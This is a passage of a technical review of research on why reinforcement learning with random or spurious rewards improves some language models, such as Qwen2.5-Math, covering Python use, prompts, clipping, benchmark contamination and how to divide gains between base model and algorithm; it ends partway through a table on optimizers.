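Forcing answers to open with a single sentence raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 64.4% without any training. The losses are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 41.6% to 22.2%, and a slight increase in Python use can't explain this because the model already used Python in 92% of its answers. The forced opening must have disrupted its answers in some other way, and may have done the same to the Llama models.

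During RL, the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers with Python rose to about 90% within 15 steps under most rules. It rose more slowly under random rewards but eventually reached 95.6%. Shao and colleagues then sorted the 500 test problems by whether the model used Python before training and after 150 steps. The last two columns divide up the gain, using their counts:

| Reward rule | Accuracy at step 150 (%) | Answers with Python at step 150 (%) | Share of gain from problems that switched to Python (%) | Share from problems without Python both times (%) |
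|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 78.2 | 47 | 25 | 43 |
| Majority vote | 76.4 | 72 | 50 | 21 |
| Wrong answer | 73.6 | 86 | 59 | 15 |
| Format | 71.4 | 93 | 75 | 7 |
| Random | 65.0 | 82 | 82 | 21 |

(The last row adds up to more than 100% because the model got slightly worse on problems it solved with Python both times.)

Averaged over the five rules, 58.3% of the gain came from problems where the model switched to Python, but this share differed greatly between random and correct rewards. Under random rewards, the switch accounted for most of the gain. Under correct rewards, Python use rose and then fell, and the largest share of the gain came from problems that the model answered in ordinary language both before and after training. Two runs with similar final scores can therefore have improved the model in different ways.

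Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, did worse with Python, and correct, majority-vote and wrong-answer rewards all reduced its use of Python. Problems where it switched from Python to ordinary language accounted for 93.9% of the average gain.

More frequent use of Python can't fully explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with random rewards. Python use rose from 65% to 82%, which would have added 5.6 points if accuracy with and without Python had stayed the same. Overall accuracy rose by 15.6 points over the same period. On problems where the model switched to Python, accuracy rose from 24% to 69%, which is higher than its original accuracy with Python.

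Two further experiments changed the reward to test the role of Python directly. In the first, any answer containing the word "python" earned a reward. After 20 training steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used Python in more than 99% of its answers. The Qwen2.5-Math models improved at least as much as they had with the forced sentence, while other models improved little.

The second experiment withheld the reward from any answer that contained Python. The format reward then no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The wrong-answer reward still worked just as well on MATH500, though its gains on AMC and AIME were smaller. Correct rewards still helped. OLMo2-7B-SFT, which had got worse under the plain format and wrong-answer rewards, gained 8.9 and 5.5 points under the restricted versions. Code reasoning is therefore one cause of the gains in Qwen2.5-Math, but at least the wrong-answer reward can also work without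 it.

Repetition is another possible cause. Qwen2.5-Math models repeat themselves more than Llama and OLMo 2 models, but usually not when they write Python. Rewarding any answer that didn't repeat the same string more than ten times also raised the Qwen2.5-Math models' scores, but helped the other models little or not at all.

### Nonsense in the prompt

Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a starting score of 49.4% with its default prompt. Shao and colleagues tried four other prompts, including a block of "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text.

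| Prompt | MATH500 before RL (%) | Answers the grader could read (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen default | 49.4 | 78.9 |
| "Math Problem:" | 55.8 | 72.1 |
| Detailed formatting instructions | 61.6 | 93.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2 | 85.4 |
| Lorem ipsum | 68.8 | 84.1 |

Adding meaningless text to the prompt raised the score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards. The share of readable answers rose by about 5 points, which explains only part of the gain. Not every random passage helped, and the researchers give this one as an example of how sensitive the model is to its prompt.

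A large part of the random-reward gain may reflect a poor starting prompt. With three of the prompts, including the default, the model's scores differed by up to 14 points before RL but were similar afterward.

The same concern applies to comparisons of algorithms. The experiments by Xiong and colleagues on rejection sampling and by Zhu and colleagues on wrong answers both relied heavily on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Their rankings may still hold, since every method started from the same model. But a large gain over that model's starting score is weak evidence that an algorithm used its rewards well.

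### One training problem, or no answers at all

Shao and colleagues also tested two published methods that had worked well on Qwen models with very little supervision. One-shot RL trains on a single problem with a correct reference answer. Test-time RL (TTRL) trains on the test problems themselves, without their answers, and rewards answers that match the model's current majority vote. The majority-vote rule above instead used fixed votes on separate training problems.

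Both methods strongly improved Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5 models. One-shot RL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 26.0 points, only 3.1 points less than training on the full set of problems with correct answers. They often brought no gain on the Llama and OLMo 2 models.

The methods might still work on other model families with more tuning. Shao and colleagues used the same one-shot RL training problem for every model, although the team that introduced the method had suggested that different models may need different problems. They also left out a term that encourages variety from one-shot RL, and did little tuning of TTRL for the new models. Such details matter even within the Qwen family. Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8% in their one-shot run, while the original team's trained model scored 71.2%.

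### Later tests on OLMo and other models

Ettinger and colleagues used random rewards to check Olmo 3 for contamination. They had removed overlaps between its training data and the test problems, and reasoned that random rewards would bring out any memorised solutions that remained. When they trained the base model on Dolci RL-Zero with random rewards, its scores on every benchmark stayed flat or fell.

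They read this as evidence that the data were clean. The result is consistent with clean data, but it would be stronger evidence if random rewards reliably exposed contamination. Llama and OLMo 2 models also failed to gain from random rewards, and a model might have memorised solutions that this kind of training does not bring out.

Random rewards can also help an OLMo model on newly generated problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took versions of OLMo 2 7B saved at different points in its development and trained each for 500 RL steps on synthetic arithmetic word problems. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. At the end of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards added 4.3. Five billion tokens into mid-training, random rewards added 26.8 points.

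That last average combines two very different outcomes. The model started at 13.5%, and four of the eight runs finished between 59.0% and 77.5%. Given that average, the other four must have averaged roughly 8% to 17%, so they gained little or nothing. Across twelve mid-training versions, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three.

In the same study, Olmo 3 7B also gained a lot from random rewards, but only later in mid-training. This doesn't contradict the check by Ettinger and colleagues, which used harder benchmarks and different training problems. SmolLM2-1.7B, a Hugging Face model, gained a lot from correct rewards but little from random ones at every stage tested.

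Chen and colleagues, in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report that random rewards also helped some models outside the Qwen family, including a distilled Llama. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that only correct rewards gave Qwen2.5 models sustained gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, even though random rewards had seemed to help them on older benchmarks.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of spurious rewards also depends on the mix of training prompts. According to Mao and colleagues' summary of the results, Qwen2.5-Math improved when it trained on mathematics problems with random rewards, but when it trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, it improved little on MATH and got worse on AMC.

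The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new RL methods on several model families and adding a control run with spurious rewards. If the control gains nearly as much as the new method, the method's own reward probably isn't responsible for most of the improvement. One control run may not be enough, though. With the OLMo 2 version that gained the most on average, a single run would have been about equally likely to show a huge gain or almost none.

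## Why can training on random rewards improve a model?

A random reward carries no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement must come from the model, the prompt or the way the algorithm turns rewards into updates. The most likely explanation is that some models can already do a task much better than they score before training, and even undirected updates can shift them to a better way of answering. Researchers disagree about what causes this shift and which existing knowledge or skills it brings out.

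### Why the average push is zero

When a strong model is trained on random rewards, most of the rewarded answers are correct, but that doesn't explain why the model improves. Shao and colleagues point out that GRPO also penalises the unrewarded answers, and most of those are correct too. Suppose 12 of 16 rollouts are correct and a coin toss decides each reward. On average, the rewarded and unrewarded groups each contain six correct answers and two wrong ones. GRPO makes the rewarded answers more probable and the unrewarded ones less probable, so the two effects cancel.

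The same holds for any mix of answers. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the advantages of the G rollouts in a group always sum to zero. The coin treats every rollout alike, so all G expected advantages are equal. Equal numbers that sum to zero must each be zero:

G × E[A] = 0, so E[A] = 0

The coin also ignores what the answer contains, so the advantage is independent of the answer's gradient. Without clipping, this gives

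expected update = E[A] × E[gradient] = 0

A single update can still be large. Chen and colleagues report in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the average size of an advantage is about 0.97 in groups of 16. The updates therefore keep changing the model's weights, but in no preferred direction. An explanation of the gains has to show either how these changes acquire a direction or why undirected changes would help some models.

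### Clipping as a hidden push

Shao and colleagues argue that clipping supplies the direction. Clipping removes a token's gradient once its probability ratio has moved past a limit in the direction the advantage favours. With the usual setting of 0.2, the effect under random rewards depends on the ratio:

- Between 0.8 and 1.2, positive and negative advantages both count, and they cancel on average.
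- Above 1.2, only negative advantages count, so the average push is downward.
- Below 0.8, only positive advantages count, so the average push is upward.

Clipping therefore tends to pull a token back toward the probability it had when the model wrote the rollouts. For tokens that were already very likely, it can only pull upward. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never pulls it down but still pulls it up below 0.68. A token at 0.5, an example from *Reasoning or Memorization?*, has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, and clipping pulls it back from both sides.

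The downward pull does not affect tokens with a probability above 0.833 (1 divided by 1.2). Over many updates, likely tokens should become even more likely, and the model should rely more on its existing habits. One of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habits is writing Python, which is correlated with correct answers. Clipping would affect Llama and OLMo 2 models in the same way, but Shao and colleagues argue that those models have no equally useful habit to strengthen.

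Their experiments partly support this. The average probability that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave to the tokens in its training answers rose over 300 steps with clipping on and stayed roughly level with it off. They then disabled clipping in three ways: deleting it from the code, using all the rollouts in a single update, and generating only enough rollouts for one update. The last two keep every ratio at 1, so clipping never applies. The standard run gained about 21 points on MATH500, but none of the three alternatives produced a dependable gain in 650 steps.

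The single-update versions made only an eighth as many updates, so they had less opportunity to drift, which confounds the comparison. The version with clipping deleted from the code made the full number of updates, but its results varied greatly with the random seed, and some runs reached high accuracy while others got worse. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper, from June 2025, but the abstract of their February 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation.

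### Evidence against the clipping explanation

Chen and colleagues trained the same model on the same problems, with the same learning rate, group size and clipping limit. Clipping acted on about 0.1% of tokens on average and never on more than 0.2%. MATH500 accuracy sometimes fell with clipping and often rose without it, so clipping can't be necessary for the gains.

They also calculated that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes. This alone doesn't rule out the correction as the cause of the improvement, because the ordinary part averages zero under random rewards and the correction does not. Random pushes partly cancel, so their combined effect grows with the square root of the number of updates, while the effect of a steady push grows in proportion to the number. At a ratio of 17 to 1, a perfectly steady push would catch up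 after 17² = 289 updates, and the 300-step runs by Shao and colleagues made 2,400. The real correction is not perfectly steady and may be much smaller than a seventeenth of the ordinary part. Still, the improvement in runs without clipping is stronger evidence against this explanation than the small size of the correction.

Changes in entropy don't explain the gains either. Under random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping, meaning the model became more confident, and rose without it. Accuracy could improve in both cases. Chen and colleagues derived why entropy can rise when the average push is zero. For a choice between two options without clipping, entropy falls on average if the likelier option has a probability below about 82%, and rises if it is above that.

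In their view, clipping mainly keeps training stable. In their unclipped runs with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 the gradients exploded and performance dropped sharply.

Both teams saw unclipped runs improve. They disagree about how often this happens, but more about what to conclude from it. Chen and colleagues' summary of the gains averages six runs per model, which is a small number for such an erratic process.

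### Memorised test problems

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (July 2025) concludes that random rewards mostly uncover memorised solutions in Qwen2.5. To test for memorisation, the researchers gave models the first 60% of each test problem and let them continue with the most probable token at every step. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the continuation matched the rest of the text exactly.

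| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A few exact matches would prove little, because some endings are easy to guess. When shown 80% of each problem, all three models completed 4% to 5% of LiveMathBench exactly, even though it is newer than the models. Such guessing could not account for a match rate of 54.6%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 problems without seeing how the question ended, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen answered 2% correctly and Llama 1%.

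These results show that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen much of MATH500, but they don't show that memory produced the gains from random rewards. To test that, the researchers created problems that no model could have seen by randomly generating arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, once with five-step expressions and once with ten-step ones.

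The answers often had many decimal places, so a pass-or-fail reward would almost never have been positive. The "correct" reward in this experiment therefore gave credit for coming close:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(error, 1) − 0.5 × min(error / size of the true answer, 1)

With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually scored higher than the best of 16 answers from the starting model. Random rewards gave unstable results, with small gains on five-step problems that faded on ten-step ones. Inverting the reward, so that better answers earned less, made performance collapse quickly.

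The arithmetic problems are new, but they are also a different kind of problem from those in MATH500. Random rewards may help on competition problems by leading the model to choose a better strategy, and a long calculation leaves little room for that. A fairer test would use new problems of the same kind as the old ones. Mao and colleagues come closer to this, with synthetic word problems that resemble GSM8K. Four of eight runs from one OLMo 2 checkpoint made very large gains on these problems with random rewards. The model had surely seen similar problems, but it is unlikely to have memorised the answers to these.

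*Reasoning or Memorization?* also uses the clipping argument to explain why the model produces memorised answers. The tokens in these answers tend to have high probabilities, so they are not subject to the downward pull, whereas a typical token in a ten-step calculation has a probability near 0.5. The doubts about clipping also apply to this version of the contamination explanation. However, undirected movement could also lead the model to produce memorised answers, so the evidence of contamination does not depend on the clipping argument.

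### Looking for memory inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They tracked perplexity, which is lower for text the model predicts better, during training on wrong answers. On MATH500, the perplexity of the answers fell while the perplexity of the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. They infer that Qwen was strengthening a shortcut from particular questions to stored answers, while becoming somewhat worse at modelling text in general.

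They then copied internal activations from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the accuracy gain this recovered. Copying the activations of the feed-forward blocks, which earlier research had linked to stored facts, recovered more accuracy than copying those of the attention heads. Recovery stayed high through layers 18 to 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. From this and other measurements, they conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall and later layers adapt to it. Scaling selected neurons up or down also let them raise or lower performance on the tests they considered contaminated.

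The neuron experiment is good evidence that these parts of the network affect the gains, but weaker evidence that the gains come from memorized answers. Yan and colleagues treated a problem as leaked if the model failed it before training and solved it afterwards. That definition would also include problems the model solved by switching to Python or putting its answer in the right format. They also picked Minerva as one of two contaminated tests because its scores changed so much, but Qwen could complete only 0.4% of Minerva's problems in the 60% test.

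Accuracy also rose slightly on LiveMathBench, where the model had no memorised answers to recall, so memorisation may not be the only cause. It rose on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues, whose study focuses on memorisation, tentatively attribute this to better formatting and abilities the model already had.

### Starting scores that were too low

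Random rewards may look powerful partly because the starting score understates what the base model can do. A chat template wraps each question in conversation markers, and a purely pretrained model has had no instruction tuning to prepare it for them. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen's official template sharply lowered the MATH500 scores of both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. During RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score largely returned to its original level without the template.

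*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text brought the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to within 2 points of the MATH500 score it reached after training on random rewards. One standard error on this 500-problem test is also about 2 points at that level, so training on random rewards did not measurably improve on the placeholder prompt. Training on correct rewards still did clearly better.

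In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Nikhil Chandak, Shashwat Goel and Ameya Prabhu compared the starting scores in several RL papers, including the one on spurious rewards, with higher scores that others had reported for the same models. They argued that part of the apparent benefit of RL came from the low starting scores. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues raise a similar objection, attributing the random-reward gains to quirks of the algorithm and the evaluation. In Oertell and colleagues' experiments, random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes damaged it.

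A low starting score explains why the model had so much room to improve, but not how updates that average to zero improved it. One possibility is that a random change is more likely to help a model that is answering badly because of its prompt than one already near its best. Training from each prompt with many random seeds would test this. If the idea is right, gains should shrink as the starting prompt improves.

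### Does a stronger model gain more?

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards favour models that already get most answers right. They measure how much support the correct answers lose when coin tosses replace correct rewards. If n of G rollouts are correct, then with correct rewards each correct answer gets an advantage of 1 − n/G before any division by the standard deviation. The correct answers together get n(G − n)/G. With coin tosses, their expected total is zero. The expected loss, which the paper calls damage, is therefore

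expected damage = n(G − n)/G

This formula is symmetric in right and wrong answers. In a group of 16, the expected damage is 3 whether 12 answers are correct or only 4. It is highest, at 4, when the group is evenly split. So the formula alone can't explain why strong models would do better than weak ones.

The argument needs a further theorem that separates two kinds of mistake, rewarding a wrong answer and failing to reward a correct one. When more than half the answers are correct, groups in which the first mistake is more common contribute no more to the expected damage than groups in which the second is. Their share shrinks as the number of correct answers grows. The last column of this table shows how often the first mistake outnumbers the second in a group of 16:

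| Correct answers out of 16 | Expected damage | Rewarded wrong answers outnumber unrewarded correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 | 96% |
| 8 | 4.0 | 40% |
| 12 | 3.0 | 1% |
| 14 | 1.75 | Below 0.1% |

Random rewards thus seldom reinforce a strong model's wrong answers on balance. That may make training less harmful, but it doesn't explain why accuracy would rise. The damage is measured relative to training on correct rewards, so a model can suffer little damage and still not improve. The expected total advantage of the correct answers remains zero in every row.

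The link between a model's strength and its gains from random rewards has better support from experiments than from theory. The distilled Llama, which began at 65.6%, also improved when training included clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a weaker model, did not make similar gains. A model's strength also depends on how hard the problems are. When Chen and colleagues trained on past AIME problems instead of the easier DeepScaleR set, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated without improving much. The distilled Llama and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model from Alibaba, improved steadily at first.

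Chen and colleagues argue that the Llama result rules out contamination as the explanation. But they also describe the distilled Llama's base model and teacher as contaminated on MATH500, so the result shows only that the effect isn't confined to Qwen. The failure of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is more informative because, if that model is also contaminated, as they suspect, then contamination isn't enough to produce a large gain. The distilled Llama also writes long answers, so part of its improvement could come from finishing more of them within the token limit, the effect Yang measured in other RL-trained models.

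### The same answers and coin tosses, given to two checkpoints

A model's current score alone doesn't show how much training can improve it. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on their synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. Mao and colleagues designed another experiment to test random rewards.

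The researchers took two versions of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each version wrote a set of answers. The researchers assigned random rewards to the answers and trained both versions on each set, with the same rewards for both. They repeated this 16 times, with 500 updates per run. Scores are in percent and gains in points.

| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Starting score | Mean gain | Best final score |
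|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more on average from both sets of answers. Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for this difference, because within each pair the same wrong answers earned rewards by luck. Something about the model being trained must also matter. Mao and colleagues suggest that the checkpoint had skills it wasn't yet fully using.

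Most of the average gain in the row with the 80.0% best score comes from that one run. It gained 66.5 points, which adds 4.2 points to the average of 16 runs, so the other 15 must have gained only about 0.4 points each on average. With answers from the mid-training checkpoint, the gains don't depend on a single run. Without each checkpoint's best run, the mid-training checkpoint still gained nearly 12 points on average, and the earlier checkpoint about 2.3.

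A more basic reason for caution about best runs is that finding the best of 16 requires checking their answers against the correct ones, which brings back the information that random rewards were supposed to exclude. The best run shows what a model can reach through updates that ignore correctness, but the mean is what someone should expect from one run.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced every math question in training with random tokens. They started from a checkpoint 50 billion tokens into mid-training, which scored 20.5%. One version of the prompt kept the instructions to solve the math problem, show the reasoning and give the final answer in a set format, while the other consisted entirely of random tokens. They ran each version 32 times.

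With the instruction, the best run finished at 68.5% on real test problems, while no run without it scored above 23% at any evaluation. The gain is again a best-run result, but it is hard to attribute to memorised training problems because the prompts contained none. The instruction was apparently enough to make the model behave as if it were solving mathematics, and random updates then changed that behaviour. Mao and colleagues report the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They accept that the change may be shallow. For example, the model may have become more reliable at producing answers it could already work out.

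They found that later checkpoints again responded more strongly to a form of supervised fine-tuning that masks the numbers, which suggests that the pattern isn't specific to RL.

### When random rewards work

If the effect depends on what a model can already do, it should vary between tasks as well as between models. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Mirage or Method?*. They call the match between a model's abilities and a task "model-task alignment" and measure it by pass@k before training. They trained the models with DAPO, using mathematics problems for the mathematics tests and logic puzzles for the other tests.

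KOR-Bench was important for their argument because its questions depend on rules supplied in the prompt. Its Operation questions define new mathematical symbols, and its Counterfactual questions describe worlds where ordinary facts don't hold. Both models had a high pass@k on these two categories. Neither could complete any truncated Operation question exactly, even when given 80% of it. The table gives accuracy in percent.

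| Test | Qwen: before | Qwen: correct rewards | Qwen: random rewards | Llama: before | Llama: correct rewards | Llama: random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 |
| KOR-Bench Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| KOR-Bench Counterfactual | 17.2 | 79.6 | 30.8 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 87.2 |
| KOR-Bench Logic | 8.0 | 46.4 | 6.8 | 28.8 | 34.4 | 23.6 |
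| KOR-Bench Cipher | 4.8 | 20.4 | 3.6 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| SynLogic puzzles | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 45.2 | 62.7 | 32.7 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 32.1 |

Random rewards raised both Qwen's and Llama's scores on Operation, with no sign of contamination. Llama gained 8.8 points, although random rewards made it worse at mathematics. The effect of random rewards therefore depends on the task as well as the model. Correct rewards beat random ones on every test in the table, and on the unfamiliar tasks, usually only correct rewards helped.

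Model-task alignment doesn't fully explain these results. Qwen gained 8.7 points on SynLogic with random rewards, although it initially had almost no success there. Llama barely changed on Counterfactual, though its high starting score left little room to improve. Single-attempt accuracy is also a poor predictor of gains, since Qwen started higher on BBH than on Operation but got worse on BBH. A fixed pass@k threshold would make it easier to predict new cases. Qwen's large gain on Operation may partly reflect a low starting score, because a reward for format alone added 10 points.

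Qwen2.5-7B's 16.7-point gain on MATH500 also conflicts with Shao and colleagues, who saw no clear gain from random rewards on that model. One team used DAPO and the other used GRPO, with different clipping limits and handling of uninformative groups. These differences might explain the conflict, but neither paper tests whether they do.

Wu and colleagues found the same broad pattern with other weak training signals. Test-time RL raised Llama's Operation score from 60.4% to 83.6% but left its SynLogic score at 0.8%. Learning only from wrong answers raised Qwen's MATH500 score to 68.7%, close to the 71.0% from full training, but did not improve its SynLogic score. Learning only from correct answers raised that score to 24.8%. This fits the earlier suggestion that penalising mistakes helps only if the model's other options are good.

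Llama's results on mathematics fit less well. Wu and colleagues consider Llama weak at mathematics, yet learning only from wrong answers raised its MATH500 score from 32.5% to 36.9%, slightly more than learning only from correct ones. DAPO normally discards groups with no correct answers, which may be why this training did not cause the harm that Xiong and colleagues observed.

### Explanations that can hold together

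Many of these explanations are compatible because they concern different parts of the process. A badly matched prompt can make Qwen2.5-Math-7B perform below its real ability. Memorised solutions, Python code and better formatting can each produce the improvement, sometimes on the same problem. Random changes during training can shift the model toward any of these, and clipping can bias it toward outputs that are already likely. Model-task alignment describes when a model has such unused ability, and the experiments on OLMo checkpoints suggest that mid-training can create it.

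The stronger versions of these explanations conflict with the evidence. Clipping can't be necessary if unclipped runs improve. Contamination can't be the only source of gains if models improve on Operation questions and newly generated word problems. Current accuracy can't be the whole explanation if two checkpoints respond differently to identical answers and rewards.

The causes may also differ between models. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated at first, then rose and stayed high at every nonzero reward probability they tested. OLMo 2 runs from the same checkpoint ended either far above their starting score or close to it. The consistent rise in Qwen2.5-Math-7B suggests a push in one direction, which clipping would provide, while the split among the OLMo 2 runs looks more like chance.

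Chance could also explain why gains last once they appear. If all 16 answers to a problem begin by choosing Python, the advantages for that choice sum to zero, so random rewards no longer push the model toward or away from Python. The same would be true of a bad habit that every answer shared. Repeating the Qwen experiment with dozens of seeds, with and without clipping, would show whether most runs move toward the better habit or the published ones were lucky.

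## How can a gain be divided between base model and algorithm?

Researchers can divide a gain between base model and algorithm only within a chosen set of models and algorithms, and a different set gives different shares. The usual method is a two-way model, which treats each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + base effect + algorithm effect + interaction + noise

The base effect is the difference between one model's average across all algorithms and the overall mean. The algorithm effect is the difference between one algorithm's average across all models and the overall mean. The interaction is the extra amount specific to a particular pairing of model and algorithm. Noise is the variation between runs that differ only in random seed.

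### A worked example

Xiong and colleagues ran six algorithms, including rejection sampling, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The mean of the twelve average scores is 40.75%. Qwen averages 54.58% and Llama 26.92%, so the base model effects, measured as differences from that mean, are +13.83 and −13.83 points.

| Algorithm | Qwen | Llama | Algorithm effect | Interaction on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
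| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 | −1.65 | −0.63 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 | +1.10 | +0.42 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 | −1.70 | +1.02 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 | −1.05 | −1.03 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 | +1.60 | +0.12 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 | +1.70 | +0.12 |

For GRPO on Qwen, the parts add up to 56.3 (40.75 + 13.83 + 1.60 + 0.12). The interactions on Llama are the same size as those on Qwen but have the opposite sign. Each pairing has only one score, so the last column also contains noise.

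Squaring each effect and adding up the squares over the twelve scores shows how much of the variation each source accounts for. The base model accounts for 98.6%, the algorithm for 1.1%, and interaction plus noise for 0.2%.

Applying the same method to gains means subtracting the starting scores, 23.6 from every Qwen score and 13.1 from every Llama score. The algorithm effects and interactions stay the same, because the subtraction is the same for every algorithm on a given model. The average gap between the models shrinks from 27.7 points to 17.2, because 10.5 points of it existed before training. The base model's share falls to 96.5% and the algorithm's rises to 2.9%.

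Final scores show which model ends up better, not which one improves more, which is measured by the gains. Any error in the starting scores also affects the gains. If a better prompt had raised Qwen's starting score by 10 points without changing its final scores, the gap in gains would have been 7.2 points instead of 17.2.

Both sets of percentages depend on what the table happens to include:

| Scores in the analysis | Base model (%) | Algorithm (%) | Interaction and noise (%) |
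|---|---|---|---|
| Final scores | 98.6 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Gains | 96.5 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Final scores, plus both models before training | 68.6 | 27.3 | 4.1 |
| Final scores, if Llama had averaged only 2 points below Qwen | 27 | 61 | 12 |

Adding the untrained models treats "no training" as a seventh algorithm, so the algorithm's share also includes the benefit of training at all. The last row is hypothetical. It shrinks the gap between the two models and leaves the differences between algorithms unchanged, which is enough to make the algorithm the largest source of variation.

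The split also depends on the order in which the two changes are made, because the base model and algorithm interact. Untrained Llama scores 13.1% and GRPO-trained Qwen scores 56.3%, a difference of 43.2 points. Replacing Llama with Qwen first adds 10.5 points, and GRPO then adds 32.7. Training Llama with GRPO first adds 15.3 points, and switching to the trained Qwen then adds 27.9. GRPO therefore accounts for 76% of the gain in the first order and 35% in the second. Averaging the two orders gives 56%, but this divides the interaction equally by convention and doesn't measure what caused it.

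Even a well-defined share can be very uncertain. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) applied a two-way analysis to agents in small grid worlds, varying the reward function and the training seed. On one task, the reward function accounted for an estimated 50% of the variation, with a confidence interval from 0% to 90%.

### Algorithms that change places

The interactions in the twelve runs were small, but they can exceed the algorithm effect. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* trained Qwen2.5 Instruct models of several sizes on GSM8K, using the same software and data. Its comparison at both 1.5B and 7B covers SFT, DPO and three other preference-tuning methods, IPO, KTO and SimPO. GSM8K accuracy, in percent, was:

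| Method | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |

SFT is the best method at 1.5B and the worst at 7B, and the order is reversed for SimPO. In a two-way analysis of the five trained rows, interaction and noise account for 6% of the variation, and the average effect of the algorithm accounts for 1%. Averaging over the two sizes therefore hides most of the differences between algorithms.

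The 1.5B runs trained all the weights, but the 7B runs used LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. At 3B, switching between the two changed accuracy by at most 1.6 points for the three methods tested, so LoRA probably didn't cause the reversal.

Answer format is a better explanation than mathematical ability for most of SimPO's lead over SFT at 7B. A more flexible rule for finding the answer in a response would lower SimPO's score by 4.9 points and raise SFT's by 3.9, shrinking the lead from 9.4 points to about 0.6. Format made little difference at 1.5B, so SimPO's large deficit there reflected weaker mathematics.

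The reversal doesn't directly concern RL, because the study ran GRPO only on the two smallest models. Its version of GRPO trailed SFT and DPO by 1.5 points at 0.5B but beat every other method at 1.5B, with 58.0%. The paper suggests that the 1.5B model produced enough correct answers to learn from. The differences between methods also depended on the test. At 1.5B, the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K, the source of the training problems, but only 0.5 points on MATH.

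In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied GRPO and PPO on Qwen and Llama models. Their main experiments all use GRPO and vary the optimizer, the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the weights. Most RL runs use AdamW, which, unlike plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), adapts the step size for each weight and carries over momentum from earlier steps.

These are average scores, in percent, over five mathematics tests and one science test, with answers of up to 8,000 tokens:

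| Optimizer | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
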